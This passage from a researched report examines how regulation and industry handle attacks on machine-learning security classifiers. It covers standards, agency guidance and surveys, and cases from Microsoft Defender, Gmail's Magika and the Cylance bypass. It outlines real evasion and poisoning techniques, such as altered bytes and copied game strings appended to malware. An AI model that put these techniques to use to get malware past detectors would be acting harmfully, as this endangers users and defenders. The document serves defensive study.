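EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is a broader AI security standard that grew out of a 2025 specification and a British code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, assess AI-specific threats such as data poisoning, and test systems for security before release. Operators must also test systems before deployment. These requirements apply only to organisations that adopt the standard. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the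 standards for the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Guidance from security agencies

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, is mainly useful against poisoning. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes, and limiting who can edit the data. They also recommend checking for anomalies and cleaning the data before training. Checksums can't detect that a record was false when it arrived. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also showed that well-placed poisoned data can get past outlier filters, so the advice on tracing sources is at least as important as the advice on cleaning.

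The second guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dates from December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies led the work with partners in Europe, Canada and New Zealand. They advise operators to test AI away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. They also warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

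This approach assumes that the model may fail. If an attacker fools a pump controller, a separate mechanical limit can still stop the pressure from rising too far. That limit may protect people better than a small gain in the controller's robustness, but it doesn't measure how easy the controller is to fool.

### Aviation, medical devices and industrial control

**Aviation.** Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft products, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. In the concept paper, EASA says an applicant should define the conditions in which the model will operate, document how it prepared the data, and verify that the trained model stays stable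 and copes with adverse conditions. The applicant should also identify AI-specific security threats and show that its protections work. EASA treats feature engineering in the paper as a step in preparing data, not as a defence against attackers, and does not make adversarial training compulsory there. The joint process standard from SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to give manufacturers a common way to produce this evidence, but it is binding only if a regulator or contract requires it.

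**Medical devices.** US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of reasonable cybersecurity before sale. FDA guidance on how to do this is not binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade reviewers another way. The agency recommends a threat model, security tests and a description of the device's protections. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it lists data poisoning and model evasion among the risks and recommends that makers describe the model's features, how they selected them, and the loss function used in training. This would help a reviewer spot a feature that is easy to fake, but the maker still chooses the features and the training method. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028, although the Commission can limit duties that device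 law already covers equally well.

**Industrial control and power.** The North American grid rules, NERC CIP, are binding on the operators they cover. Operators must test changes to the most important systems before using them, to check that existing security controls still work. The rules were written for computer systems in general and do not require robust features or adversarial training. IEC 62443, the main international series on industrial security, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Article 15 will apply to critical infrastructure in the EU from December 2027, but only where the AI is a safety component. Machinery will follow its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it that apply by August 2028. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical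 specifications on AI and functional safety was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

### Results or particular techniques?

| Text | Binding? | Choice of technique | Main evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Open | Technical file, test reports, stated performance |
| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft | Alternatives allowed with reasons | Threat analysis, attack tests, acceptance criteria |
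| NIST terminology report | No | Describes three defences against evasion | None required |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Covers assessment, not defence | Proofs or statistical estimates, if used |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Open | Threat analysis and security tests |
| Agency guidance on data and operational technology | No | Recommends data checks and fail-safes | None required by law |
| EASA concept paper | No | Open | Verification of stability, robustness and security |
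| FDA rules and guidance | Security duty yes, guidance no | Open | Threat model, security tests, model description |
| NERC CIP | Yes, for covered operators | No rule on model training | Tests of system changes |

None of these texts requires adversarial training or robust feature selection. The binding ones require either a general result, such as appropriate or reasonable security, or a process, such as testing changes. Where EASA and the FDA deal with features, they ask developers to describe their choices but don't ask them to pick features that resist attack.

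Regulators have good reasons to leave the choice of technique open. Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences, so a law that required a popular one could soon force companies to use a defence that no longer worked. The right choice also depends on the system. A rule requiring monotonic models would suit many malware detectors but not the slow-attack detector, and a rule requiring adversarial training would make some weak detectors worse, as happened on HIKARI21.

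Critics complain that the word "appropriate" leaves robustness almost undefined. One provider could test a detector at a small attack budget and call it robust, while a stricter provider could test it at a larger budget and reject it. A third could raise the detector's robustness score by flagging more harmless traffic. All three could produce signed test reports that a buyer would struggle to compare.

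Regulators could fix much of this without choosing a defence. They could require every provider to report what the attacker knew and could change, the detection rate at several attack budgets, the false positive rate, and the result of an adaptive attack. They would still have to decide how much risk to accept in each sector, since missing one attack in ten may be tolerable for a spam filter but not for a model that controls a gas valve.

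## What operators and vendors do in practice

Companies decide for themselves whether to use robust features or adversarial training. Most detailed public accounts come from firms that filter malware and email. These firms are describing their own products, so they have an interest in showing that their defences work.

### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

In late 2018, Microsoft added its first monotonic models to Defender, its antivirus product, drawing on the study by Incer and colleagues. By 2019 it was running three such models. These models do not use any feature that makes a file look harmless, including a valid digital signature, because criminals sometimes pose as real businesses to obtain signing certificates. LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in early 2019, carried a trusted signature.

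The first of these models were logistic regressions. Forbidding negative weights also removes the harmless-looking features, so these models apply both defences in one step.

Microsoft reports that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three models blocks malware that the rest of Defender misses. It acknowledges that monotonic models catch less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both. The 200,000 figure suggests that the extra model is useful, but it doesn't measure robustness, because some of that malware may have got past the ordinary models for reasons unrelated to added content. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

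It is unclear whether Microsoft still uses these models. Microsoft's undated list of Defender's components includes them, but it uses the product name Defender ATP, which the company dropped in 2020.

*Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018) describes a poisoning attack that Microsoft faced in 2017. The attackers guessed that a model relied mainly on time, traffic and digital certificates, and sent fake data to mislead it. The defenders added models that used other features, rather than removing features, and the combined models filtered the fake data out of the training set.

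### Gmail tried adversarial training and chose something else

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Magika with the Gmail team's permission. Magika is a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of an attachment and identifies its file type, so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs may miss the malware.

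Google had published the weights of Magika, its file-type classifier, and Gmail was using the same ones, so anyone could attack with full knowledge of the model. Changing 13 bytes disguised the file type in 90% of cases without breaking the file format. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not flag and removed its .pdf extension. The missing extension might make some recipients less likely to open the file.

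Retraining the model from a different random start as a defence cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained several substitute models could regain most of that loss. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time.

Adversarial training also made Magika less accurate on unaltered files, and the researchers did not pursue it further. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. At 97%, Magika would misidentify 20,000 more files per million attachments.

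Gmail adopted a version of Magika that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. The scrambling uses a single round of AES, a standard cipher, because more rounds hurt accuracy. This step adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded about 20% of the time.

This defence depends on secrecy and is neither robust feature selection nor robust training. An attacker who obtained the key and the weights could still evade the model. Replacing a leaked key would also require retraining the network, so the key isn't the easily replaced secret that Carlini and colleagues have in mind.

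### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, found that the antivirus product CylancePROTECT was unusually likely to treat files from a popular video game as safe. Its researchers copied text strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. According to Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

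SC Media traced the problem to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, a fix for false alarms gave attackers a way to evade the detector, much like the exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules. The detector had treated the game's strings as evidence that a file was safe, although anyone could copy them.

The company, by then part of BlackBerry, disputed that the bypass was universal. It prepared an update but played down the impact, as SecurityWeek reported. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, quotes the company's description of three changes:

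- The software that extracts features now checks for tampering.
- The model detects when certain features carry too much weight.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The last change is a rare documented example of a vendor selecting features for robustness, although it came after release. The company's description includes no detection rate for the updated model. CERT/CC expected the update to stop the strings Skylight had used from working and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but it did not expect an easy fix for the underlying weakness.

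In 2019, Microsoft described what appears to be the same attack and presented monotonic models as the key to preventing it. The reasoning is sound, but Microsoft competes with Cylance, and its account doesn't report any test of the attack on Defender.

### A plan is not a deployment

*Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes a threat detector built with "adversarial learning", which trains attack and defence models together. It catches more than 95% of malicious inputs on adversarial benchmarks. The detector has to check live traffic, and faster hardware and software cut its response time from 1,240 milliseconds to about 8.

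They write that this work "will enable" Microsoft to deploy the detector, so deployment was still only planned in November 2025. They don't name the benchmarks, give a false positive rate or compare the detector with an ordinarily trained one, so the 95% could reflect robust training, an easy test or a detector that flags too much.

### What the surveys counted

Company announcements cover only firms that publish them, so researchers have also asked practitioners directly. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners about attacks they had seen and measures their organisations took. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer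 and colleagues (2023) asked what outsiders could access. The newest of the four studies is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations, 18 of them large | Do you secure your machine-learning systems? | 3 yes, 22 no, 3 unclear |
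| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Has anyone got around your AI system? | 17.3% yes, but only 3.6% described an attack on the learning itself |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 practitioners | What can outsiders access? | Enough for evasion with full knowledge: 4.1%. Enough for evasion without seeing the model: 34.6% |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 professionals | What would security measures affect most? | Accuracy, according to about two-thirds |

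None of the four shows how many organisations select robust features or use adversarial training. Even the three organisations that told Kumar and colleagues they secured their systems may have meant other measures, such as limiting who can log in.

The introduction to Kumar and colleagues' interview study says that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, and Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) repeats this figure. The study's detailed results, however, give 22 out of 25, because three government bodies did not answer clearly. Most of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields, so organisations in general may have been doing even less at the time.

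In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked which of seven measures, including security testing, each organisation used. They analysed the total number of measures, which doesn't show how many organisations tested their models. Organisations tended to use more measures if they had experienced an attack, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer, but their size made no significant difference.

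Kakkad and colleagues published their survey in 2026 but recruited some of its 12 participants at a 2023 conference, so its findings are older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had come across security weaknesses in machine-learning projects. One participant warned that attackers could easily evade feature extraction in security software, the problem robust feature selection is meant to solve.

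### Why companies hold back

Lost accuracy has the best evidence, because Google measured the loss before giving up on adversarial training. The survey of professionals by Kakkad and colleagues also supports this, but with opinions rather than measurements.

It is harder to judge whether a defence is worth its cost, because nobody knows how likely an attack is. Grosse and colleagues (2023) argue that companies will use a defence only if it costs less than the damage they expect from the attack. Suppose a successful evasion would cost a company €2 million and a defence costs €100,000 a year. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year, the expected loss is €20,000, so the defence costs more than it could save. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is €200,000, and the defence pays for itself if it prevents at least half of that loss.

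Known incidents are few and often ambiguous. Only five of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey described attacks on the machine learning itself. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. In a clearer case of poisoning, people hired to label training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

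Many practitioners in that survey also thought evasion did not apply to them. Eleven said outsiders could not access the data their model reads, ten said the attack did not fit their use of the model, and seven doubted anyone would bother. Some were probably right, since 48% in the 2023 survey said outsiders could not query their model.

Another obstacle is unclear responsibility for making models robust. Kumar and colleagues found security analysts who assumed that machine-learning libraries from large companies were already hardened against attack. One organisation expected its cloud provider to supply robust algorithms. But a provider cannot easily choose robust features for a customer, because it doesn't know which measurements the customer's attackers can change. Only five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of the subject, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

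Security teams also have to deal with ordinary threats, which may seem more pressing. One analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that much research assumes attackers unlike those found in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradient calculations. They also examined the commercial phishing detector described earlier and counted 9,000 pages in July 2022 that it was uncertain about, almost twice the 4,600 that Vassilev and colleagues give. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the evasive ones that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

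"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that attackers would not bother with gradients, partly because a model is usually only part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and the verdict is not immediate, so spammers struggle to learn which change worked.

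The other reason is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last, so they may have spent more time to reduce their number of queries. Researchers rarely measure such effort. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

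elShehaby and Matrawy apply this argument to network intrusion. They point out that outsiders are not meant to query an intrusion detector and that its features constrain one another. In their view, most defences against gradient attacks cost a lot and bring little benefit in this field. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews of practicality overlooked how modern models change over time, which gives an attacker a moving target.

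Access figures from 2023 partly support this case. Eight of 11 published query-based attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and about 29% of practitioners allowed outsiders at least 100. Attackers with full knowledge are much rarer, at 4.1%. Both percentages count people who skipped the access questions as giving no access, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

However, an incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and a company whose detector missed an attack may never find out how the attacker did it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim. Microsoft said in 2020 that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had increased notably over four years, but it was launching a security framework at the time and had reason to stress the danger.

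Gmail is a stronger counterexample. Nasr and colleagues argue that because Magika's weights were public, a gradient attack on it was easier than writing malware that could fool a specialised scanner. Nobody has shown that criminals used this route, but an attacker looking for the easiest method could have chosen it. Which method is easiest can also change as AI reduces the effort attacks require.

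Attackers can beat a model by guessing. The people who poisoned Microsoft's data in 2017 guessed its main features, and the Cylance bypass needed only text from a game. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument therefore weakens the case for training against PGD more than the case for choosing features that are hard to fake. A monotonic model resists added content whether the attacker calculated it or copied it from a game.

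### Hospitals, power grids and aircraft

All the deployments described above protect email or computers. The surveys included some people from safety-critical fields, but they do not make up for the lack of examples from those fields. Kumar and colleagues interviewed five healthcare organisations and two banks, and note that none of the organisations they interviewed had physical products such as cars or drones. The 2022 survey had 18 participants from healthcare and found no significant link between an organisation's field and its number of security measures. It had no questions about which features participants' models used or how the models were trained.

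*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, says that security tools with AI components are already in use in factories, power plants, and oil and gas facilities. It lists discarding features and adversarial training as defences. Its only source for feature selection is the work of Zhang and colleagues, who tested their method on spam and PDFs. Brink and colleagues did not test any of the defences in practice and warn that little is publicly known about real attacks.

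More recent material from industry is mostly about policy. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from critical infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The coalition represents industrial security companies, so it has an interest in the result. The paper makes 18 recommendations to the US government, covering basic cybersecurity, the use of AI in defence, and keeping services running during disruption. These recommendations are not evidence that any plant has hardened a model.

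None of these sources describes a bank, grid operator, aircraft maker or medical-device maker that used either defence and measured the result. Some may have done so without publishing the results. A device maker's cybersecurity file for the FDA could contain such tests, for example, but these files are usually confidential.
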